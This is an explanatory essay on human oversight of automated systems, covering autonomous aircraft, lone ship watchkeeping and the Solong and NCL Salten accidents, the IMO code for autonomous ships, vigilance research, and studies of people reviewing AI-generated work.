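Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, began flying an automated Cessna Caravan in October 2026 at Albuquerque's main airport, which handles both military and civilian traffic. The company says the aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). The flights are part of a federal programme that collects data on new kinds of aircraft, and they will expand to other airports in the region.

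In Reliable's design, a remote pilot supervises from a ground control centre. When the company flew a Caravan with nobody aboard in California in 2023, one pilot watched it from about 50 miles away. Reliable does not appear to have published a ratio of pilots to aircraft for the Albuquerque flights or for later commercial service.

Remote piloting could save money even if each pilot supervises only one aircraft at a time. A pilot who flies parcels to a small town in the morning may wait there all day for the return flight, whereas a remote pilot could spend that time supervising another aircraft. The savings are limited where every flight leaves the same hub at the same hour. Larger savings would require each pilot to supervise several aircraft at once.

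Merlin, a company based in Boston, puts the supervisor in the aircraft instead. Its software flies from take-off to landing and can respond to controllers' spoken instructions. Merlin has been seeking certification from New Zealand's aviation authority, which the FAA would then recognise. It plans to start with one pilot aboard each aircraft and reduce crews later. On a Caravan this saves no wages at first. On a military transport or a larger freighter that needs two pilots, the software could eventually replace one of them, which again raises the questions that EASA's researchers could not answer.

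### What a second pilot and a remote pilot can oversee

A second pilot in the cockpit does well on most of the four-part test. Both pilots see the same instruments, hear the same radio calls and can watch each other, and either can disconnect the autopilot immediately. But false satellite signals can still show both of them the same wrong position without setting off an alarm.

Overruling the other pilot is harder, as the Portland crash showed, although airlines now train co-pilots to take control if a captain doesn't respond to a challenge. The pilots usually share the take-offs and landings, which keeps some of their skills in practice, but hours of cruise add little. They also face pressure from the timetable, but unlike most people who oversee machines, they will be on board if a problem they let pass causes a crash.

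A remote pilot has less information than one on board. The aircraft can transmit its instrument readings and camera images, but not the smell of smoke or an unfamiliar vibration unless it has sensors for them. The pilot's ability to intervene depends on the data link, so the aircraft needs a safe plan for losing contact. Pilots will also lose their flying skills if the software does all the flying, and someone who supervises only automated aircraft may never have had them.

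The time a remote pilot has for each aircraft depends on how many aircraft the pilot oversees. Suppose each aircraft needs a pilot's full attention for 2% of its flying time, independently of the others. A pilot overseeing ten aircraft would then have two or more needing help at once about 1.6% of the time, or roughly one hour in 60. Storms and radio failures affect many aircraft together, so the figure could be much higher on days when they occur. A company could keep spare pilots on duty, but each one would reduce the savings from having one pilot oversee several aircraft.

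## Officers on watch and remote masters in shipping

One officer often keeps watch alone on a cargo ship, whereas no airline may leave one pilot in charge of an airliner for a whole flight. International watchkeeping rules allow this in daylight if the weather, visibility and traffic make it safe, and call for a second person as lookout after dark. The officer may spend hours as the only person checking a ship that largely steers itself, and some companies now want to move that officer ashore.

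### What runs by itself on a cargo ship

Autopilots have held ships on a set heading since the 1920s. On newer ships they can follow a route drawn on an electronic chart, including the turns. The radar tracks other vessels, calculates how close each will pass, and can sound an alarm if one will come too near. On most modern ships nobody is in the engine room at night. Sensors monitor the engine, and an alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin if a temperature or pressure goes out of range.

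The bridge navigational watch alarm system, or watch alarm, monitors whether the officer on watch is responsive. The officer has to press a button or show some other sign of activity at a set interval of between 3 and 12 minutes. Otherwise, a light flashes on the bridge. An alarm sounds there 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds it sounds in the cabin of the captain or another officer. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, requires the watch alarm to be on whenever a ship is under way at sea.

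The crew do the rest. The reasons in the last column are inferred.

| Work | Who does it | Why people remain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping watch on the bridge | An officer, with a lookout after dark | Rules, and capability in heavy traffic |
| Repairing engines and pumps at sea | Engineers | Capability |
| Painting, greasing and cleaning | Seamen | Mostly cost |
| Mooring | Most of the deck crew | Mostly cost, since some berths have automatic mooring |
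| Fighting fires and rescuing people | Everyone aboard | Rules and capability |

Many shipping rules assume that someone is there to follow them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, reviewed its safety treaties and found provisions that relied on people to fight fires, secure cargo, do maintenance and respond to alarms on the bridge, according to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*.

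### How crews became smaller

An ocean-going cargo ship in the 1950s had a crew of about 40, while a far larger one today usually has 20 to 25. Much of the reduction was in the engine room. On the Japanese freighter *Kinkasan Maru* in 1961, officers could control the engine from the bridge, and later ships had enough sensors and alarms for the engineers to sleep at night.

SOLAS used to require larger ships to carry a radio officer who could send and receive Morse code. In 1999, a satellite and digital radio system for distress calls fully replaced that arrangement, and other officers could operate it after a short course. Most shipowners stopped employing radio officers soon after the rule changed.

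In the late 1980s, Japan operated "pioneer ships" with a crew of 11, using extra automation and sailors trained for both deck and engine work. Few shipowners followed, largely because they could hire a bigger crew from the Philippines for less than 11 Japanese sailors cost. At least some jobs on today's ships therefore remain because of cost rather than capability, since shipping companies showed more than 30 years ago that they could manage without them.

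### What removing the rest would cost

Crew wages are often the largest item in a ship's daily running costs, which exclude fuel, port charges and the cost of the ship itself. In the 2009 edition of the textbook *Maritime Economics*, Martin Stopford put the crew at 42% of the running costs of a ten-year-old bulk carrier, and running costs at 14% of its total costs, so the crew accounted for about 6% of the total. The figures are old, and the share varies with fuel prices and the type of ship, but they show that removing the crew would free up little money to pay for whatever replaced it.

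The engine is the biggest difficulty in running a ship without a crew. Large ships often burn heavy fuel oil, which is cheap but dirty, so engineers have to keep cleaning filters and fixing leaks. A ship that nobody can repair at sea needs spare machinery, a cleaner fuel or both. If a bulk carrier burns 30 tonnes a day for 250 days a year, and a cleaner fuel costs $200 a tonne more, the extra fuel alone costs $1.5 million a year. A crew of 20 at an average of $75,000 a post would cost the same. These figures are illustrative.

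The owner of a crewless ship must also pay for a shore centre, communications that keep working when one link fails, and teams to do in port what the crew used to do at sea. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) adds remote-controlled anchors and emergency towing gear that nobody aboard has to handle to these costs. But the owner saves more than wages, because the ship needs no cabins, galley or fresh water, and has less wind resistance without a tall deckhouse.

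The best-known estimate of these costs and savings came from MUNIN, a European research project that ended in 2015. It estimated that, in its standard scenario, an uncrewed bulk carrier would be worth about $7 million more to its owner over 25 years than a conventional one. That is a small gain over such a long period, and a modest error in the cost of fuel or equipment would eliminate it. The project planned to put a crew aboard for port approaches and expected each operator ashore to watch about six ships on the open sea.

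Removing the crew saves more per container on a small ship than on a large one. If a crew of 12 costs $900,000 a year, that is $1,125 for each container space on a ship with room for 800. A crew of 24 that costs $1.8 million a year adds only $90 per space on a ship with room for 20,000. Removing drivers changes the economics of small haul trucks in the same way. Small ships on short routes also return to port often, so a shore team can reach them before a minor fault becomes serious. Some of these routes are short enough for batteries and electric motors, which need much less attention than a diesel engine.

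### *Yara Birkeland* and later ships

*Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian ship with room for 120 containers, has most of these advantages. It runs on batteries and carries fertiliser a few miles along the coast from a factory to a larger port. When the fertiliser company Yara announced the ship in 2017, it expected the ship to operate without a crew by 2020. Press reports at the time put the price at about $25 million, three times that of a conventional ship of the same size, and said annual running costs could fall by up to 90% without fuel or crew. A Norwegian state grant of about 134 million kroner, then roughly $17 million, covered most or all of the difference in price.

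Yara's ship entered commercial service in 2022 and still operates under human supervision, according to Kasimatis's *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, published by the ship certifier DNV. Yara has already paid for the automation, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay in running the ship without people aboard. The remaining obstacle is more likely to be proving to the authorities that this is safe. The ship is also subsidised and sails one short route, so it is weak evidence of whether other owners would make money from the same design.

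In China, *Zhi Fei* was the first ship to carry containers autonomously for an entire voyage, according to The Maritime Executive. Japan's *Genbu*, a coastal container ship, can navigate itself but has a crew. Some much smaller vessels have nobody aboard, such as *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre Norwegian survey vessel whose operators work ashore. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) describes the number of crewless and remotely operated ships as limited, with more trials succeeding. On almost every cargo ship, therefore, the officer on the bridge must still notice when the automatic steering is taking the ship into danger.

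### The *Solong* collision

On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship *Solong* was sailing from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam. Its captain, Vladimir Motin, took over the bridge at 07:00 and kept watch alone, according to Riviera's report on the interim findings of Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. At 09:47 the ship, travelling at about 16 knots (30 km/h), hit *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the Humber estuary with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel aboard. An explosion killed Mark Pernia, a seaman at *Solong*'s bow.

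The tanker had been visible on *Solong*'s radar display for 36 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Six years for captain after fatal collision*. At 16 knots, *Solong* would cover nearly ten nautical miles in that time. Motin had ample time to turn, call for help or slow down.

Motin denied being asleep or away from the bridge. He told the jury that he had pressed the wrong button when he tried to take the ship off autopilot. According to STV News' *Russian ship captain jailed for fatal North Sea crash*, the prosecution replied that he would have noticed the mistake at once and that the ship had no mechanical or electronic fault. The jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, and in February 2026 the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

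In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge (Baker, 2026) preferred the explanation that Motin had not been keeping a proper lookout and did not realise the tanker was ahead until about the moment of impact. The alternative was that he had seen the tanker and then failed to steer clear or raise the alarm. The judge did not say in the sentencing remarks what Motin was doing instead of keeping a lookout.

The watch alarm was off, and Baker found that Motin routinely sailed without it and knew this broke the SOLAS rules. Baker did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. It could have woken a sleeping captain or alerted others to an empty bridge, but a captain who was awake and not looking ahead could have pressed its button every few minutes and still hit the tanker.

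A dedicated lookout would have been a better safeguard against that kind of failure, since a second person might have asked about the tanker. Neither ship had one, and the officer on the tanker was nearly ten hours into a 12-hour watch. Visibility was also patchy, which weakens the case for leaving one person alone on the bridge, even in daylight.

### The *NCL Salten* grounding

Ten weeks later, the container ship *NCL Salten* was heading up Norway's Trondheim Fjord towards the port of Orkanger when it ran ashore at Byneset at 05:06 on 22 May. It stopped about seven metres from a house. The ship had been travelling at about 16 knots with 16 people aboard (Schuler, 2025, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*). The second officer, who was alone on watch, admitted falling asleep. Nobody was hurt, but the ground beneath the house was unstable and the residents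 had to move out for several months.

The watch alarm was off here too. The captain had not turned it on when leaving the previous port, and kept the key after the second officer took over at midnight, so nobody else could turn it on. The captain told the court that a problem with the cargo and the ship's draught (the depth of its hull below the water) had been a distraction during the handover, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*.

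In August 2026 a Norwegian court gave the captain of the *NCL Salten* a 30-day suspended sentence over the ship's grounding. The court found the captain inattentive rather than deliberately careless (Levold, 2026, *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*). The second officer denied negligence and was due to stand trial separately, probably in the autumn.

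A working alarm would have been much more likely to help here than on *Solong*, because the officer was asleep. The captain's lawyer argued that the ship was moving so fast that it might have run aground even with a working alarm, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. Whether it would have depends on when the officer fell asleep and how the alarm was set. At the shortest setting, the alarm would have sounded in the captain's cabin three and a half minutes after the officer's last sign of activity, and the ship would have covered just under one nautical mile in that time. At the longest setting, it would have covered more than three. The alarm on the bridge would have sounded 15 seconds before the one in the cabin and might have woken the officer.

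*NCL Salten* may have had a lookout earlier in the night. A contributor to the forum thread *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway* wrote that a seaman serving as lookout went off watch at 04:20, when it was already light. This is a weak source, but the account fits the usual practice of sending the lookout away after dawn. If the account is right, the person most likely to notice a sleeping officer left less than an hour before the ship ran aground.

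### Whether cost left one person on the bridge

No court or investigator has so far blamed either accident on crew size or cost-cutting. The Maritime Executive's *UK reports says neither ship had lookouts despite patchy visibility* notes that *Solong* and *Stena Immaculate* both had more people aboard than their minimum safe manning, the smallest crew a ship may legally sail with. *NCL Salten* had 15 people aboard besides the officer on watch. Both container ships had someone else aboard who could have kept lookout on the bridge.

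Cost may still have had an indirect effect. A seaman who stands on the bridge all day cannot paint, grease or clean, so keeping a lookout there in daylight means hiring another seaman or putting off maintenance. The minimum crew is also a low standard. The country where a ship is registered sets it, and owners can choose where to register.

On ships with three officers to share the work, a watch usually lasts four hours. *NCL Salten*'s second officer took over at midnight and was still on duty after 5 a.m. Sharing the watches among fewer officers saves a salary but makes each watch longer. Nobody has shown that the long watch caused the officer to fall asleep. MAIB (2025) said that its investigation of the *Solong* collision would examine manning and fatigue, so its conclusions may provide better evidence than the criminal trial, which had to decide only whether Motin was guilty.

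Similar incidents suggest that automation itself makes falling asleep easier. In October 2024 the chief officer of the cargo ship *Kairit* sent a seaman on a routine safety check at about 05:00, then sat down and fell asleep. The ship nearly ran aground in Danish waters (Maltese Marine Safety Investigation Unit, *MV Kairit*, 2025). In 2020 the skipper of a Norwegian fishing boat fell asleep while the boat followed its planned route, and it struck a fish farm and later sank. NSIA's *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre outside Øksfjord* (2021) observes that the navigation system required no input from the skipper, and that steering by hand near port would have helped the skipper stay awake.

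Steering by hand would also give officers the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended, without any spending on equipment. But the officer has to stay at the wheel, which makes it harder to keep a good lookout alone.

### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first international code for remotely operated and autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. It took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments can choose whether to apply it. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). It does not cover warships or high-speed craft.

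The code applies to individual functions, so a ship with a full crew may need approval for navigation software that does the officer's job. An ordinary autopilot doesn't make a ship autonomous. The government that registers the ship decides whether existing rules are enough or whether the code should also apply. The code's general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship".

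Every ship must still have a human master, the legal term for the captain, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore. A ship can have successive masters during a voyage, but only one at a time, and a new master should have enough time to become familiar with the situation before taking over.

The code asks more of the people in charge than to be available. They should be able to:

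- understand and interpret what the system reports
- supervise it and check its decisions where appropriate
- intervene or override it when necessary

The code says that the override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it controls. It also says that people should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control. It doesn't specify how many minutes are ample, and the time needed is different in mid-ocean and in a crowded strait. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has no provision about time.

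The draft code for autonomous ships can define a function as autonomous and still require people to oversee it. Its definition covers systems that act without human intervention under specified conditions, and someone can watch such a system without taking part in each decision. Friedman (2026), working from the draft in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, saw a contradiction between the two. The objection is stronger against another provision, under which the people in charge should "always be able and prepared" to take over, because that becomes harder the less the system needs them.

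Under the code, the master should be aboard if anyone else is, which has a large effect on costs. An owner who follows this provision cannot bring the master ashore and leave three engineers on the ship. Remote operators can share the watch with the people aboard, which might reduce the crew by an officer or two. But the master can move ashore only when everyone else has left, and by then the owner has had to pay for nearly everything else an uncrewed ship needs, including machinery that can run without engineers and equipment to fight fires, drop anchor and pick up people in distress.

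According to Kasimatis, the code is voluntary because autonomous ships vary so much and regulators want to learn from experience first. Governments will keep approving projects one at a time. The IMO's safety committee was due to begin planning a trial period in December 2026. The IMO expects to work on a mandatory version from 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

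### One master for several ships

The code limits a ship to one master at a time but sets no limit on how many ships one master may have. Its provisions are clearly written for remote operations centres that run more than one ship. Such a centre should have a separate manning document for each ship and an overall plan for dividing the watches. Its screens should sort alarms by ship and allow an operator to pass one ship's alarms to a colleague. If a government has approved a centre for one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

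The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea may be stricter. It requires each ship to be in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. A government could read this as requiring a separate master for every ship, or as allowing ships to share a master as long as each always has one in charge. The code leaves the question to each government for now.

The savings from giving a master more ships shrink quickly. Suppose that filling one master's post around the clock takes five people at $150,000 a year each, or $750,000 in total. If the master handles three ships instead of one, the annual cost per ship falls from $750,000 to $250,000, a saving of $500,000. Going from three ships to six saves another $125,000 per ship, and going from six to twelve saves $62,500. An owner therefore has a much stronger reason to go beyond one ship per master than to go beyond six.

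Emergencies also limit how many ships one master can oversee. Under the code, when an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control that ship until the emergency is over. A master with six ships would have to hand the other five to somebody else, who should have time to become familiar with them first. The safest arrangement is a spare master who already follows all the ships. Two masters with six ships each and one spare would cost $187,500 per ship on the same figures, which is still cheaper than one master for every three ships with no spare. A centre could afford the spare, but it would save $62,500 per ship without one, and it might go years before it needed one in an emergency.

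Software might reduce the need for attention by handling most encounters with other ships on its own. But as of May 2026, most autonomous navigation systems could not interpret sound signals or radio calls from other ships, according to The Maritime Executive. Until they can, a master has to listen as well as watch, and would find it difficult to follow the radio traffic around six ships at once.

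### Whether the person in charge has control

A lone officer on the bridge looks well placed by the four-part test. The officer has radar, charts and a view from the window, can change course without asking anyone, and usually has many minutes to act. Routine watches keep some skills in practice, though the autopilot does most of the steering. The timetable and long hours put the officer under pressure. On both *Solong* and *NCL Salten*, the person on the bridge had almost all the information and controls needed to avoid an accident but did not use them. The test assumes that the overseer is awake and paying attention, which is hard to guarantee when one person works alone.

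A remote master could do better in this respect. People in a control room can notice when a colleague is falling asleep, and they can go home after a shift instead of spending months aboard. A centre with dozens of staff could also bring in a replacement at short notice, which a ship at sea cannot do.

Like a remote pilot, though, a remote master depends on sensors and a communications link, and doesn't feel the ship begin to roll dangerously. If the link fails, the ship should enter a "fallback state" that its designers chose, such as holding its position or anchoring. Stopping may be the safest response in open water but a poor one in a busy shipping lane, so the designers have to make some of the master's decisions before the voyage begins.

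The loss of seagoing skills would take longer to become a problem. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those of officers at sea, so the first ones will probably have spent years aboard ships. But governments may count work in a remote centre as sea service when they renew an operator's certificate. A remote master could therefore stay qualified for decades without handling a ship in bad weather, and could lose practical knowledge of the work, as mine controllers may.

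The legal scholar Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls the main danger a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. For example, the law requires a master to help people in distress at sea, but a master ashore can do so only if the owner has equipped the ship to pick them up without a crew.

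Neves da Luz therefore argues that the trial period should count voyages without accidents and also test what happens when several ships raise alarms together, when a connection deteriorates, and when a master tries to override the system with little time left. Near misses and failed interventions would be especially useful evidence, but companies may be reluctant to report them because this could lead a government to allow fewer ships per master.

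## How much oversight the remaining roles provide

Neves da Luz's "capability gap" can arise in any job that automation leaves to people, not only that of a ship's master. The table applies the four-part test to the main roles described so far. The judgements are informal and describe how each job usually works, not what an ideal worker could do in it.

| Role | Why it is still human | What the person sees | What the person can stop | Skill and time | Pressure | Oversight |
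|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft loader | Mostly cost | Bags and the hold | Belt loader | Daily practice, short turnaround | Departure time | Good in the hold, slight elsewhere |
| Grocery picker in a shop | Cost | The whole order | That order | Daily practice | Probably speed | Good for the order |
| Warehouse picker | Capability, increasingly cost | One product at a time | Own station | Daily practice, seconds per item | Quotas | Weak |
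| Picking-robot helper | Capability | One image of a difficult pick | That pick | Seconds | Up to 50 robots | Very weak |
| Denver baggage watcher | Capability | Bags passing overhead | The whole system | Enough of both, but long idle spells | Little | Weak in practice |
| Lasher | Capability | Containers at close range | The crane above | Daily practice | Sailing time | Good for securing, slight for placement |
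| Remote quay crane operator | Probably capability | Every lift, on camera | The crane | Practice on every lift | Moves per hour | Good while the operator guides lifts |
| Yard crane operator | Capability | Moves that need help | Those moves | Occasional practice | Several cranes | Weak |
| Mine controller | Capability | About 25 trucks on screens | Any truck | Little spare attention | Heavy workload | Moderate |
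| Flight engineer (until the 1980s) | Rules and contracts, later cost | All the aircraft's systems | Many faults, but the captain decided | Practice on every flight | The captain's rank | Good |
| Second airline pilot | Rules, perhaps capability | What the first pilot sees | The autopilot, at once | Regular take-offs and landings | Timetable | Strong |
| Lone ship's officer | Rules and capability | Radar, charts and the view ahead | Course and speed | Usually many minutes | Long watches | Strong on paper, unreliable alone |
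| Remote pilot or ship's master | Rules and capability | Transmitted data | The craft, if the link holds | Skills may fade | Possibly several craft | Unproven |

### Cheap labour and designed supervision

How much a person can oversee depends more on whether they take part in each round of the machine's work than on why their role is still human. A quay crane operator guides every lift and a second pilot hears every clearance, so both stay in practice and have their own evidence of what should happen. The yard crane operator and the robot helper see only the cases that the software flags.

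Roles that survive because labour is cheap differ from roles designed for supervision. A baggage loader stays in practice and sees the work directly, but controls only one small step. A mine controller can stop any truck in the fleet, but works far from the pit and has too little attention to spare. The difference probably comes from where employers put people. A firm that uses people to save money puts them where the manual work is, which may not be where the machine makes its mistakes. A firm that creates a supervisory job puts the person where the data arrive, away from the work that would maintain their skills.

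Several cases don't fit. The second pilot's job is largely supervision, yet it ranks highest in the table, because the two pilots swap duties and each has a colleague to question. Kroger's shop pickers have their jobs because of cost, yet they can check an order better than pickers at an automated grid. The watcher in Denver's baggage tunnel read paperbacks on the job, despite having more authority to order a stop than almost anyone else in the table.

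Truck drivers at low-wage mines provide real oversight because they can feel a wet road, which no controller can. But incidents fell steeply at the Australian mines that removed their drivers, so a role can include oversight and still make the whole operation more dangerous.

### Watching a machine that usually works

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their shifts. To find out, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Many later laboratory studies found a similar decline.

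Most people who monitor machines at work also have other tasks, however. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency, in which people monitor a machine less well because it usually works, and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for their attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about four fifths when it varied. Consistently reliable machines therefore seem to be the hardest to monitor.

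Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each took the monitoring role in a full-motion simulator and had to call out certain altitudes as the aircraft descended, a routine part of the job. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one made all nine.

The pilots did not get worse over time, though each stretch of flying lasted only about 16 minutes. Interruptions did much more harm. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment when a callout was due.

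Pilots daydreamed more when they had nothing to do but monitor. The experimenters asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 41% of the time when monitoring and 21% of the time when responsible for flying, even though the automation did most of the work in both roles. They could partly control their daydreaming. During the approach to the airport, most of it fell in the gaps between callouts and did no visible harm. The earlier arrival phase had few gaps, and pilots who reported daydreaming then had made only 68% of their callouts, compared with 91% for those whose minds were on the flight.

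Missing a callout is less serious than missing an emergency, and the other pilot in the simulator had been told not to help. Still, the result suggests that a colleague may catch less than the 90% of mistakes assumed in the earlier example of two pilots checking an altitude. If a colleague caught 75%, one entry in 4,000 would stay wrong instead of one in 10,000, which is still better than the one in 2,000 assumed for a pilot working alone.

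A second person can also be distracted by the same thing as the first. Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On* describes how the two pilots of a Northwest Airlines A320 flew past their destination in 2009 while absorbed in conversation and their laptops, and did not answer controllers for over an hour.

### Reviewing work done by AI

Someone reviewing finished AI work can take more time over it than a pilot can over a callout, but often has to notice problems without an alarm. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short computer programs. Some programs were correct, some failed an automatic check, and some contained a defect that the check missed. The instructions included a warning that passing the check did not prove a program correct.

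Participants readily noticed the programs that failed the check, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. After 34 of their 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They mostly didn't feel doubt when they missed a defect, so they couldn't have relied on it to decide when to look harder.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a program that had failed the check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

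Doctors did no better in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, but epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with each error, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. These figures imply that at least four doctors edited each faulty draft and still left the mistake in. An employer that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

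Wrong advice can also make experts worse than they would be without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

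All three experiments contained far more errors than a good commercial system would produce, and people may do worse when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three experts graded the output of 280 research runs without knowing which set-up had produced it. When the lead researcher found a design flaw and refused to approve a study, the run counted as a success because the flaw had gone no further. The lead researcher had a set point at which to decide and lost nothing by refusing, whereas a warehouse picker who stops to question an order has neither advantage.

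### Blame without control

People with little control over an automated system may still take the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators directly how much water was left, and they shut off the emergency pumps because the readings they had suggested there was too much. Newspapers blamed human error, but Elish points out that managers had also tolerated a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks and had cut corners on valve tests.

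Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on that aircraft. The autopilot had worked as certified when it handed control to the pilots, so if the system is divided into autopilot and pilots, only the pilots could have failed.

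Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had apparently been streaming a television show, so some of the blame was fair, but the job also required sustained monitoring, which people do badly.

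The argument applies to some roles in the table more than others. The captain of *Solong* had working controls and 36 minutes to use them, so the court was punishing someone who had control. A mine controller with 25 trucks, or a future ship's master with six ships, would fit Elish's description much better.

The operator does not always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Her cases are a few famous accidents, so they show that misplaced blame happens but not how often. Where it does happen, an employer has less reason to pay for a second controller or a longer handover, because someone else will be blamed for the accident.

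### Rules that require a human reviewer

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what most of them require. Law professors and engineers who insist on a human reviewer usually assume that the reviewer can do the job. Green argues that the policies also cause harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who approves each decision, and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. The supplier can likewise say that the official, not the software, made the final decision.

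The evidence above supports the first half of this argument well. The second half is plausible but harder to test, because it would require showing that agencies adopted algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. The policies remain popular, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government use of AI.

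Heavy workloads weaken oversight further. Green observes that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Green acknowledges at least one good counterexample. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own information to compare with the score. Most of the doctors and programmers in the experiments could also check, but they had to look for the information first.

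Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that any human oversight will work, and submit both to public review. Having a second airline pilot would probably meet that standard. The two-person check that the EU's AI Act requires for remote face recognition might too, but somebody would have to measure how often the second person disagrees with the first.

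### What people on the spot add

The best reply to both critics is that people near a machine notice things it has no sensor for. The pit workers who spotted the straying drill were useful because they could see what was happening without relying on the machine's own data, which a remote supervisor watching that data can't do.

Being on site is not enough for effective oversight, however. The operators at Three Mile Island were in the plant but still misunderstood the reactor's condition, because they could observe it only through instruments.

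People on site may also keep practical skills that supervisors lose, but only if they do the work themselves, as lashers do. The pilots of Flight 447 were at the controls, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor.

The case for improvisation is also mixed. It helps port drivers deal with a misplaced container, but at Three Mile Island operators improvised by switching off a safety system that was working. Authority to override a machine helps only if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree.

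### Training and practice

Knowledge of the subject seems to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had performed. Some of that improvement may have come from getting used to the task. Their confidence matched their results no better than before.

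Training people to be vigilant has a worse record. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a press release about the 747 study, suggests that no amount of selection or training will make people good at watching computers. The experiment didn't test that claim, and Casner and Schooler themselves thought pilots might learn to save their daydreaming for safer moments.

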